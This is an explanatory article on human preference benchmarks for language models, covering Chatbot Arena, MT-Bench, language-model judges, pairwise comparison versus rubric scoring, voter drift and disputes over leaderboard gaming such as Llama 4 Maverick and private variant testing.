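# Human preference benchmarks and the automated judging of open-ended model outputs

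## What is a human preference benchmark?

A human preference benchmark is a test that scores AI models by which of their answers people prefer. Researchers use these benchmarks for the large language models behind chat assistants, because people often ask the assistants for writing, advice or explanations, which can't be checked against a list of correct answers. Usually, people read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and a statistical procedure turns many such votes into a ranking of models. Because human votes are slow and expensive to collect, researchers often have another language model, called the judge, compare the answers instead. They trust the judge to the extent that its verdicts match human votes.

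Most tests of language models use an answer key instead. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a program counts how many a model gets right. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. For at least part of their scoring, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching against a key, 17.1% used a language model as a judge, and 13.0% used human ratings.

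### Why a key or a reference answer is not enough

An answer key suits questions with few acceptable answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of requests that have many. One is for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Another is for an explanation of how GDP, inflation and unemployment are related and how fiscal and monetary policy affect them, followed by the same explanation for a five-year-old. Two excellent blog posts might not share a sentence. A key could catch some wrong answers to the economics question, but there are countless right ones too, and a key provides no way to choose between two correct explanations when a child could follow only one of them. Outputs are called open-ended when many different responses can be good and no single reference is correct.

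Before chat assistants, the usual compromise was to write one or more good reference answers and count the words that a model's answer shared with them. BLEU, from machine translation, counts shared runs of one to four words and penalises answers that are too short. ROUGE comes from automatic summarisation, and its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. These measures make sense when good answers have to look alike, as translations of the same sentence do.

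In conversation, by contrast, a sensible reply can be very different from the reference reply. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active. The model's reply accepts enthusiastically and mentions a film about Turing, which is sensible, but its BLEU score is 0. On exchanges from Twitter, the best measure tested had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation at all. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure had a correlation reliably different from zero. Unreliable human ratings don't explain these results, since the ratings of two groups of raters correlated at about 0.95.

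Word overlap can also give high scores to worthless text. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) used questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which are similar to the economics request above. Copying out the question five times scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L, the longest human answer scored 21.2 against the other human answers, and their own system scored 24.4. Yet volunteers who saw the system's answer beside the human one, in random order, chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

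The case against BLEU has since become somewhat weaker. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) sampled about 900 pairs of answers that users of a public voting site had voted on. They had several language models write reference answers to the same prompts, then picked the answer in each pair with the higher BLEU score. With five references, this method matched the voter's choice in 74.2% of cases, only a few points behind large models trained on human preferences to make such judgments. Always picking the longer answer, though, matched it in 65.1%. The quality of the references also matters a great deal. With references from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the length rule. BLEU can therefore work when the references come from a strong model that writes answers close to what people like, but someone must first find out which models do.

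### Fixed or live prompts, a key or a preference

A human preference benchmark scores model outputs by which ones readers prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) classifies these and other benchmarks by where the prompts come from and what determines the score.

| | Answer key | Human preference, real or approximated |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed prompts** | MMLU; GSM8K (school mathematics) | MT-Bench; AlpacaEval |
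| **Live prompts** | Weekly programming contests such as Codeforces | Arena |

Fixed prompts are easy to use and anyone can repeat the test, but over time they end up in training data, and then a good score may show only that the model has seen the question before. Live prompts avoid this problem, but the test can't be repeated exactly. The right-hand column includes the words "or approximated" because AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to imitate human voters, shares that column with sites where people vote. An automated preference benchmark consists of a fixed set of prompts, a judge and a scoring rule that together imitate a human ranking. How well it imitates that ranking is a separate question from how good the ranking is.

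MT-Bench (MT stands for "multi-turn") can be run with human voters or with a judge. Zheng and colleagues wrote its 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a second turn that builds on the first. For instance, after the model writes the Hawaii post, the user asks for it to be rewritten so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Not all of the questions are open-ended. In one mathematics question, the user asks for the value of a cubic polynomial at x = 2 and then for an x at which the polynomial is zero. The value at x = 2 is zero, so the first answer gives away the second.

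Arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. It launched in April 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and has been called Arena since January 2026. Its June 2026 announcement, *$100M in eight months*, reports a total of more than 82 million votes.

### The gap between knowing and pleasing

Zheng and colleagues argued for preference benchmarks by comparing models built on LLaMA, a language model with no training in conversation. They made Vicuna by training LLaMA further on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.

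| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-7B, tuned on about 3,000 conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, tuned on the full set | 47.1 | 6.00 |

LLaMA-13B scores almost ten points higher on MMLU than Vicuna-7B tuned on 3,000 conversations, but less than half as high on MT-Bench. When Vicuna-7B is tuned on the full set of conversations (last row), it matches LLaMA-13B on MMLU, yet its MT-Bench score hardly changes. Either score can change a lot while the other stays about the same, so Zheng and colleagues recommended using both kinds of test.

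The scores in the right-hand column came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rather than from people. GPT-4 marked each answer out of ten, and the table shows the average over 160 turns. Zheng and colleagues had picked the 3,000 conversations from those with at least three replies written by GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore marking a model that had learned to write like GPT-4, and some of the jump from 2.74 to 5.95 may be because GPT-4 scores its own style higher. Zheng and colleagues say only that the model learned a style that GPT-4 prefers, "or approximately human". The direction of the gap is probably still right. Human voters on MT-Bench compared six models, including LLaMA-13B and the larger Vicuna-13B, and the models' win rates (the share of comparisons each one won) were similar to their win rates when GPT-4 judged. But the voters never saw the Vicuna-7B that scored 5.95, so the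 size of the gap under human scoring is unknown.

Later work narrows the claim. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared the scores of four Llama 2 chat models on 160 answer-key tests with the preferences of 2,104 paid annotators, who judged each model's answers against those of GPT-3.5. Most of the tests correlated strongly with the annotators' preferences. This does not refute the claim, because the 2023 gap was between models trained for conversation and models without that training, while these four all had it and differed mainly in size. Almost any two things that improve with size will correlate across four models. Even within the Llama 2 family, human ratings of help with language did not correlate with most of the tests, and ratings of safety correlated negatively with them.

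Some answer-key tests match human preferences better than others. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compares model rankings on tests in several languages with the ranking on Chatbot Arena. Science and mathematics tests matched the human ranking best. Rankings on a test of whether one sentence follows from another had correlations of 0.23 to 0.59 with the human ranking, depending on the language. A model's mathematics score therefore partly predicts how users will rank it, but not well enough to replace asking them.

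### Validity, reliability and the judge

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is used to measure. It is hard to establish for abilities such as "writing well", which can't be measured directly. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows from them both the term and two ways to check whether a score captures one. First, two tests of the same construct should agree, so a model that is above average on one mathematics benchmark should be above average on another. Second, the two tests should agree with each other more than either does with a test of something else, such as history trivia. Otherwise, both may be measuring some general ability to do well on benchmarks. The LLaMA figures are weak evidence of the second kind, since the preference score diverged from the knowledge score.

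Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when somebody repeats it. It is easier to achieve than validity and does not guarantee it. The rule "pick the longer answer" is perfectly reliable and agrees with human voters about two times in three, but it measures length. Readers can't assume that a published benchmark has either property. Bean and colleagues found evidence for validity in 53.4% of the articles they reviewed, and uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0%.

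A judge is a language model that picks the better answer or gives an answer a score. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the comparing kind more strictly, as a model that receives a prompt and two outputs and must predict which one a human user would prefer. Under this definition, if users prefer a confident but wrong answer to a correct but hesitant one, a judge that picks the correct answer has made an error. Someone may reasonably want a judge that picks the correct answer anyway, and agreement with users' votes is the wrong test of such a judge.

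### From the vote to the verdict nobody checks

An automated ranking depends on four steps. People vote on model outputs, and the votes are converted into scores. Researchers then check an automated judge against the votes, and finally use the judge alone for comparisons without human votes.

The voters may not be the right people to judge, or may not read closely enough. Chiang and colleagues expect Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. In each Arena battle, two unnamed models answer the same prompt and a user votes on the answers. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 battles again, checking the facts with a search engine, and the students mostly agreed with the original voters. The students disagreed with each other in 10 to 20% of cases, mostly because some prompts have no single right answer. They disagreed with the voters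 five to ten percentage points more often, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this extra disagreement to voters' slips and the factual errors they overlooked. Long answers make these errors harder to catch. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers needed about two minutes per pair of answers, and often did not know the subject well enough to tell whether an answer was correct.

Turning votes into scores gives each model a single number that depends on what people happened to ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a GPT-4 model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on movie recommendations. A site used mostly by programmers would therefore report a much larger gap between the two models than one used mostly by film lovers, even if everyone voted carefully.

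Checking a judge against human votes can make it look more reliable than it is. Agreement is high when one model is far better than the other, but a judge is least needed for those pairs. The check also cannot detect faults that the judge shares with the voters. If both favour long answers, that shared bias will raise their agreement.

Once a judge works alone, its reliability depends on whether the new cases resemble those it was checked on. Bean and colleagues, for example, used a language model to screen 2,189 articles for their review after testing it on 50 that people had labelled, which assumes that the other articles were like those 50. That assumption is modest for conference papers but bolder when a judge tested on chat answers is used to assess whole websites built by AI agents. For that case, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* supplies 6,858 new human comparisons from Arena, keeping only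 votes by people who had spent between one and ten minutes using the two sites. A judge that only reads the code lacks the information those voters got from using the sites.

### Votes that rank and votes that train

Developers also use preference votes to train models. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes how they convert the preferences into a training signal that pushes a model towards behaviour people value. They usually first train a reward model, which learns from the votes to score any answer, and then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. It hardly matters for training which models wrote the two answers, as long as it is clear which answer the person preferred. A ranking compares the models themselves, so every vote needs the names of both models attached, and every model needs enough battles against the others.

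The collections look different as a result. According to Chiang and colleagues, a well-known set of training preferences from the AI company Anthropic holds 338,704 conversations from 143 people in one language, while Arena's data in January 2024 held 243,329 from 90,051 people in 149 languages. A company can reasonably train its assistant to the taste of a small panel it has picked and instructed, but a ranking meant to show the public which model people prefer needs a much wider crowd. Developers can also use ranking votes for training, though, and a model trained on the votes of a site's users may climb that site's ranking because it has learned their tastes, without improving for anyone else.

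## Why ask people to compare two answers instead of scoring one?

In absolute scoring, a person gives a single answer a mark, say out of ten. In rubric scoring, the person checks the answer against a list of criteria, each worth some number of points. Most human preference benchmarks use comparisons instead, mainly because some people mark more harshly than others, and harshness matters much less when the same person judges both answers. However, a comparison shows only which answer is better, not how good either one is.

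### How personal standards cancel out

The theory goes back to Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that people who compare the same two specimens several times don't always give the same verdict. He supposed that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. If the typical values of two specimens are far apart, the better one wins almost every time. If they are close, it wins only slightly more than half the time. A researcher can therefore work backwards from the share of wins to the distance between the specimens:

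S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical values of what the person perceives in each specimen, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. x₁₂ is the first specimen's share of wins, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. The correlation r measures how closely the two perceptions rise and fall together.

The case for comparing depends on r, the correlation between a judge's impressions of the two specimens. Thurstone noted that a person in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both, which makes r positive. If both standard deviations are 1 and one specimen is better by one unit, it wins 76% of the time when r is 0 and 84% when r is 0.5, because the variation that affects both specimens equally cancels out. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a very fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse, and he set r to zero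 in his simplified equations. The general claim that people compare more reliably than they score comes from how later researchers read him. *Comparative judgement in education research* presents it as the assumption underlying the whole method.

Comparison also cancels out differences in how strict people are. Bramley and Oates (2010), in *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, give an example from school examinations. A severe examiner might give two pieces of work a B each and a lenient one might give both an A, yet they can still agree on which piece is better.

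Examination boards can narrow such differences by giving every examiner the same marking scheme, but Arena's voters have none. Its data from January 2024 also contained fewer than three votes per person on average, too few to work out how harsh each voter is and correct for it. If voters had given marks out of ten, random assignment would have spread harsh and lenient voters evenly across the models, so no model would have gained an advantage in the long run. But these differences would have added noise to every model's average, so the site would have needed more votes to rank them.

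Differences in taste do not cancel out in this way. Thurstone warned that his reasoning extends from one observer to a group only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens. In another paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he noted that the proportions in his law are of similar judgments, not correct ones. The method therefore suits open-ended outputs, but voters can all agree and still be wrong.

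Researchers in education still argue about how much the theory justifies. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, argue that advocates treat the psychology superficially. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, agree that nobody should take the method's validity for granted. In the tests they summarise, scores from comparisons of students' mathematics usually correlated with ordinary marks. Comparing removes differences in harshness, but it can't make up for knowledge that the voters lack. Among the tests, people who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 gave unreliable verdicts that matched those of mathematicians only modestly.

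### A direct test with practising lawyers

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested pairwise comparison against rubric scoring with 51 lawyers, whose median experience was ten years. The study used 30 realistic tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with prompts that set the same level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", for all six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness.

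For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyer then switched methods for the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling each task's judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
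| Share of single judgments that match the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Tasks where the pooled judgments put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For rubrics, the second row counts how often the answer at the higher level received the higher score, with ties counting as half.

The gap is 0.758 in the first row but only 0.127 in the second, mainly because pooling judgments magnifies a small advantage. Each task had an average of 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, and the lawyers err independently, a majority of 17 will match it about 93% of the time. With a 54.2% chance, a majority will match it only about 64% of the time. The rank correlation exaggerates the contrast further, because with only three items, swapping two neighbouring levels cuts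 it from 1 to 0.5. Guessing would score 0.5 in the second row, so comparisons beat chance by 16.9 points and rubrics by 4.2. The pooled figure is relevant to a leaderboard with many votes, and the single-judgment figure to someone who will ask one lawyer once.

Pooling removes only errors that differ from lawyer to lawyer. If a rubric rewards the wrong things, having more lawyers apply it will reproduce the same wrong order. Harshness can't explain the rubrics' poor result, because every lawyer who scored a task scored one answer at each of the three levels, so a harsh lawyer lowered all three scores. The criteria seem to have been too coarse. When Yang and colleagues compared the scores of answers from different levels on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

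The "intended order" should also be interpreted cautiously, because it reflects the researchers' instructions to one model, not how good the answers were. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience found the differences realistic. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. That is some evidence of a real difference in quality, but a judge could have been responding to style. All six qualities also rose and fell together, while a real memo may be thorough but unclear.

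The biggest problem is length. The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a rule that always picked the longer answer would have chosen the higher-level one far more often than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons with new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the "excellent" ones. The lawyers then preferred the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

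Yang and colleagues separate the part of the original preference associated with length from the rest. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the "excellent" answers would win 57.0% of the time at equal length, and about two-thirds of their original advantage is associated with length. The lawyers were not necessarily biased, since a longer legal analysis may cover more of what matters, and the rewritten answers may have improved in other ways. The lawyers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so nobody knows how much of the gap between the methods would remain. The result supports comparisons as a quick way to detect the differences this prompt produced, but it is much weaker evidence that comparisons detect better legal work.

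### Standards that rise over time

People's standards can also change while a benchmark is running, and random assignment does not help if they all shift in the same direction. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a change in Arena's votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Arena's voters could pick an answer, declare a tie, or say that both answers were bad. The last option is an absolute judgment because it depends on what the voter considers acceptable.

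Chen and colleagues kept only the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of "frozen" models, which are either dated versions that the developer promised not to change or models with fixed, published weights. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It rose in all fourteen pairs that received plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

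The ranking of the models was steadier. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024. That year, the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that pick one answer over the other) showed no trend, changing by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). The share had fallen during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, so the evidence for stable comparisons covers less than eight months.

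In a simple threshold model, a voter can change their mind about whether an answer is acceptable without changing which answer they prefer. Suppose a voter rates two answers 6 and 5 on some private scale and accepts anything above 5.5. The first answer wins. If the voter's threshold later rises to 6.5, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the answers and their order are the same as before. Because the threshold affects which battles end in a decisive vote, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stays constant only if it would have won the excluded battles about as often as the remaining ones.

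Users might instead have started asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues had no prompt texts, but they had each prompt's language, length and difficulty labels. Adjusting for these hardly changed the trend, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30 points a month. A change in who votes doesn't explain the trend either, because the same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The most likely explanation is that better models raised people's expectations, but voters may also have noticed more flaws because they read more closely, and the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

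The frozen models can also be used to correct for the drift. To check one model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that rise from the votes on its own pairs. If rejections of a model's pairs rise by eight points while rejections of the other pairs rise by seven, only one point is attributed to the model itself. Across 18 models, the correction cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. It works only as long as a site keeps old models in its battles. By design, it also removes a change that may be real, because an old model does serve people less well if they now need more from an assistant.

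### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison produces a winner even when both answers are useless, unless it offers an option like "both are bad". A model can therefore lead a ranking without being good enough for any particular job. Arena offers such an option, which partly solves this problem, but it requires an absolute judgment and so brings back the drifting standards that comparisons avoid. Chen and colleagues suggest always asking both which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable.

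The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of models. n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 129 models on Arena in the period that Chen and colleagues studied could form 8,256. Researchers don't need to compare every pair. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from several fields and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. A statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, then places all the items on one scale. Rankings of language models need far more votes because a language model writes a new answer to every prompt, while an item such as an essay stays the same in every comparison.

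Placing everything on one scale also assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used two Llama 3 models as judges and found that the larger broke this rule in 7.6% of cases and the smaller in 10.8%.

Tripathi and colleagues found that irrelevant features influence language-model judges more when the judges compare answers than when they score them one at a time. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and had each of four judges pick the better one. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change any facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 7, the preference implied by the scores flipped in only about 9%.

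A second experiment helps show whether a low flip rate just means that the scores are too coarse to register differences. It used prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When two answers followed the rules equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called them a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When one answer broke a rule but sounded more assertive, the judges often favoured it in direct comparisons, while their separate scores still identified the better answer about as often as before. The scores therefore did reflect real faults, at least ones as clear as a missing paragraph.

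This seems to contradict *JudgmentBench*, where Yang and colleagues also tested eight language models as judges and found that all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by using rubrics. Both results make sense if seeing two answers side by side makes a judge more sensitive to any difference, relevant or not. Length and intended quality went together in the legal answers, so sensitivity to either one helped a judge recover the intended order. Tripathi and colleagues changed only the style, so a judge that responded to the difference was marked wrong.

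They tested four open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with three kinds of rewriting, but no people. Some of the rewrites may also have been better answers, since MT-Bench has no rule against counting tone. The result is a good reason for caution with automated comparisons, but it does not show that human voters would do better by scoring answers one at a time.

### What rubrics offer in return

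A vote records which answer a judge preferred, but not why. Bramley and Oates raised this problem for examinations, where pupils and parents want detailed feedback and an examination board may have to justify an individual result. In *JudgmentBench*, GPT-5.4's rubric scores failed to follow the intended order. Yang and colleagues could find out why because the rubrics let them separate the points the model had awarded from those it had deducted for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

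| Intended level | Points awarded | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The "excellent" answers met more of the criteria but also lost more points to deductions, which left almost no difference in the totals. Without the deductions, "excellent" scored above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. The deductions were not necessarily a mistake, since longer answers may well contain more errors, and a client might care more about those errors than about the extra analysis. But nobody could have seen from 1,530 preferences alone that there was a choice about whether to count the deductions.

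Rubrics also avoid some other weaknesses of comparisons. A person can score one answer without seeing any others, so adding a model to a benchmark only requires scoring that model's answers. With a rubric, a benchmark can also set a pass mark. A concrete criterion, such as whether a memo cites the right section of a contract, should also be less affected by rising expectations than a general verdict of "good" or "bad", although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

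However, experts have to decide in advance what a good answer must contain, and they may leave out qualities they would recognise on reading, such as persuasiveness. They also need to know the task before they can write the criteria. Harvey's experts could do this for a fixed set of legal tasks, but on Arena nobody knows the prompt until a user types it, and the user votes within minutes.

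## How are the votes collected, and can the process be gamed?

Arena lets anyone vote on any prompt they like. This brings in far more votes than a hired panel could provide, but Arena knows little about the voters, and the companies it ranks have a lot to gain from ranking high. It therefore discards suspicious or repetitive votes and restricts how companies can enter their models. Researchers have shown that companies and voters can still push a model up the ranking, although they and Arena disagree about by how much.

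### One battle on Arena

Users start a battle by writing their own prompt. Arena suggests none, so that the prompts will be varied and reflect how people really use language models, as Chiang and colleagues explain. Once the two unnamed models have answered, the user can vote straight away or keep chatting with both until one seems better. The options are the first answer, the second answer, "tie" and "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it leaves any later votes in the same conversation out of the ranking, according to a company profile by Contrary Research.

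MT-Bench uses fixed questions and recruited voters, while Arena relies on its users for both. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the same 80 questions, so no model could benefit from easier ones. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. Each person judged answers to at least 20 randomly chosen questions, which produced about 3,000 votes. But 80 questions cover only a little of what people ask, and testing another model means recruiting voters again, whereas a new model on Arena starts collecting votes as soon as it joins the battles.

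### From a vote to the data set

Arena does not count every vote. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts on 14 July 2025. Arena now keeps a limited number of votes on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts and discards the other votes on those prompts, which make up about 10% of all votes. Without this limit, a developer could gain a lot by training its model on a few popular puzzles. The filter also has a drawback, since some questions are common because many people need the answer.

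The same update strengthened the filter for prompts meant to reveal which model is answering, such as "What is your name?" A language model labels these conversations, and Arena removes them. They account for less than 4% of votes.

Since 17 September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The changelog does not describe the test, but Chiang and colleagues had proposed one in 2024. It measures how unusual each vote is compared with earlier votes on the same two models. Because one unusual vote is weak evidence, the test combines the results for votes from the same internet address. It checks the total at five random points in the first 100 votes, so that voters cannot time their behaviour to avoid the checks.

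Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 normal users and 25 anomalous ones, who had typed nonsense or repeated themselves. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. The 12 anomalous users it missed had behaved normally some of the time, as a careful manipulator would.

In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently across all votes, and the rankings hardly changed. Since May 2026, it has also counted votes from some ordinary one-model chats that it converts into battles.

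### Which models get battles, and who pays

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, gives Arena's current rules. A model can appear in the ranking only if the public can use it, or if its developer has publicly promised to release it within two weeks. It also needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually gets more. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hide the result.

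Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models, so up to 80% may include a model that nobody outside Arena can use yet. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena gives extra battles to new and leading ones, then corrects for the uneven number of battles when it calculates scores.

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues proposed a different rule for choosing which models to pair, which favours the pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty the most. In their simulation, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates against each other as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. The reduction was much smaller for the models' overall scores, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

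In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly visitors and a total of 700 million conversations, which is eight or nine conversations for each of its 82 million votes. The site is free to the public. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, which it began doing in September 2025. The company's press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations. By June 2026, revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. But according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), customers pay for what they use, so this income may not recur.

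Arena therefore depends on companies it also ranks, and may be reluctant to adopt rules that its customers dislike. However, the best-known dispute about its fairness began before it sold any evaluations.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model on 5 April 2025. The announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, then known as LMArena. That score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download.

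Three days later, LMArena said in a statement, which Willison also quoted, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of its battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, often with emoticons.

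LMArena then tested the released version, which came 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models that the research group was tracking at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The LMArena result therefore doesn't mean that the model was weak at everything, though the two places aren't directly comparable because the lists include different models.

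Meta advertised the score of an experimental model when it launched a different one. More votes would not have solved this problem, because voters may really have preferred the experimental version. Under Arena's 2026 policy, a developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version.

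### Private testing and the luck of the best variant

Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under made-up names. Arena shares the results only with the developer, who can then choose which model to release. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests and more than 400 public models.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how much developers could gain from this. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They analysed 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main site between January and March 2025, but none from an academic lab. They identified the developers by asking the models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong.

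Testing many variants can raise a developer's score even if none is better than the others. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,300. Arena measures each score with a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly the precision that 1,000 votes provide. Some variants will be lucky and score above 1,300, and others will score below it. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

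expected excess = 1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

If the developer picks the variant with the highest measured score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants tested, from about 6 points with two variants to about 20 with 27.

Fresh votes remove this excess, because the chosen variant is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, point out that developers gain nothing from luck in private tests if the public score uses only votes cast after release. If Arena combines old and new votes, the excess shrinks more gradually. With 1,000 old votes, it falls from 15 points to about 8 after 1,000 new votes and to 1.5 after 9,000.

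Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured variant would score about 22 points above the average variant, half from luck and half from a real advantage with Arena's voters. Fresh votes would remove only the luck. Whether the remaining advantage is a problem depends on whether Arena's voters want the same things as other users.

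Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues found large gains in their simulation, but they report them inconsistently. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a normal curve with an arbitrary spread, which determined the result. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. That figure is plausible for luck alone, since the top score among 50 equally good variants would be about 11 points too high if the standard error were about 5. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that also differed in quality, so part of their larger gain came from real differences between the variants.

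They also tested the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

Singh and colleagues also said that the testing policy was undisclosed and favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. In 2025 it had tested two to three times as many unreleased models for Cohere (nine, including vision models) as for xAI or OpenAI. However, LMArena also promised in the reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants,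 so the earlier rules evidently had not made this clear.

### Who gets the battles and the data

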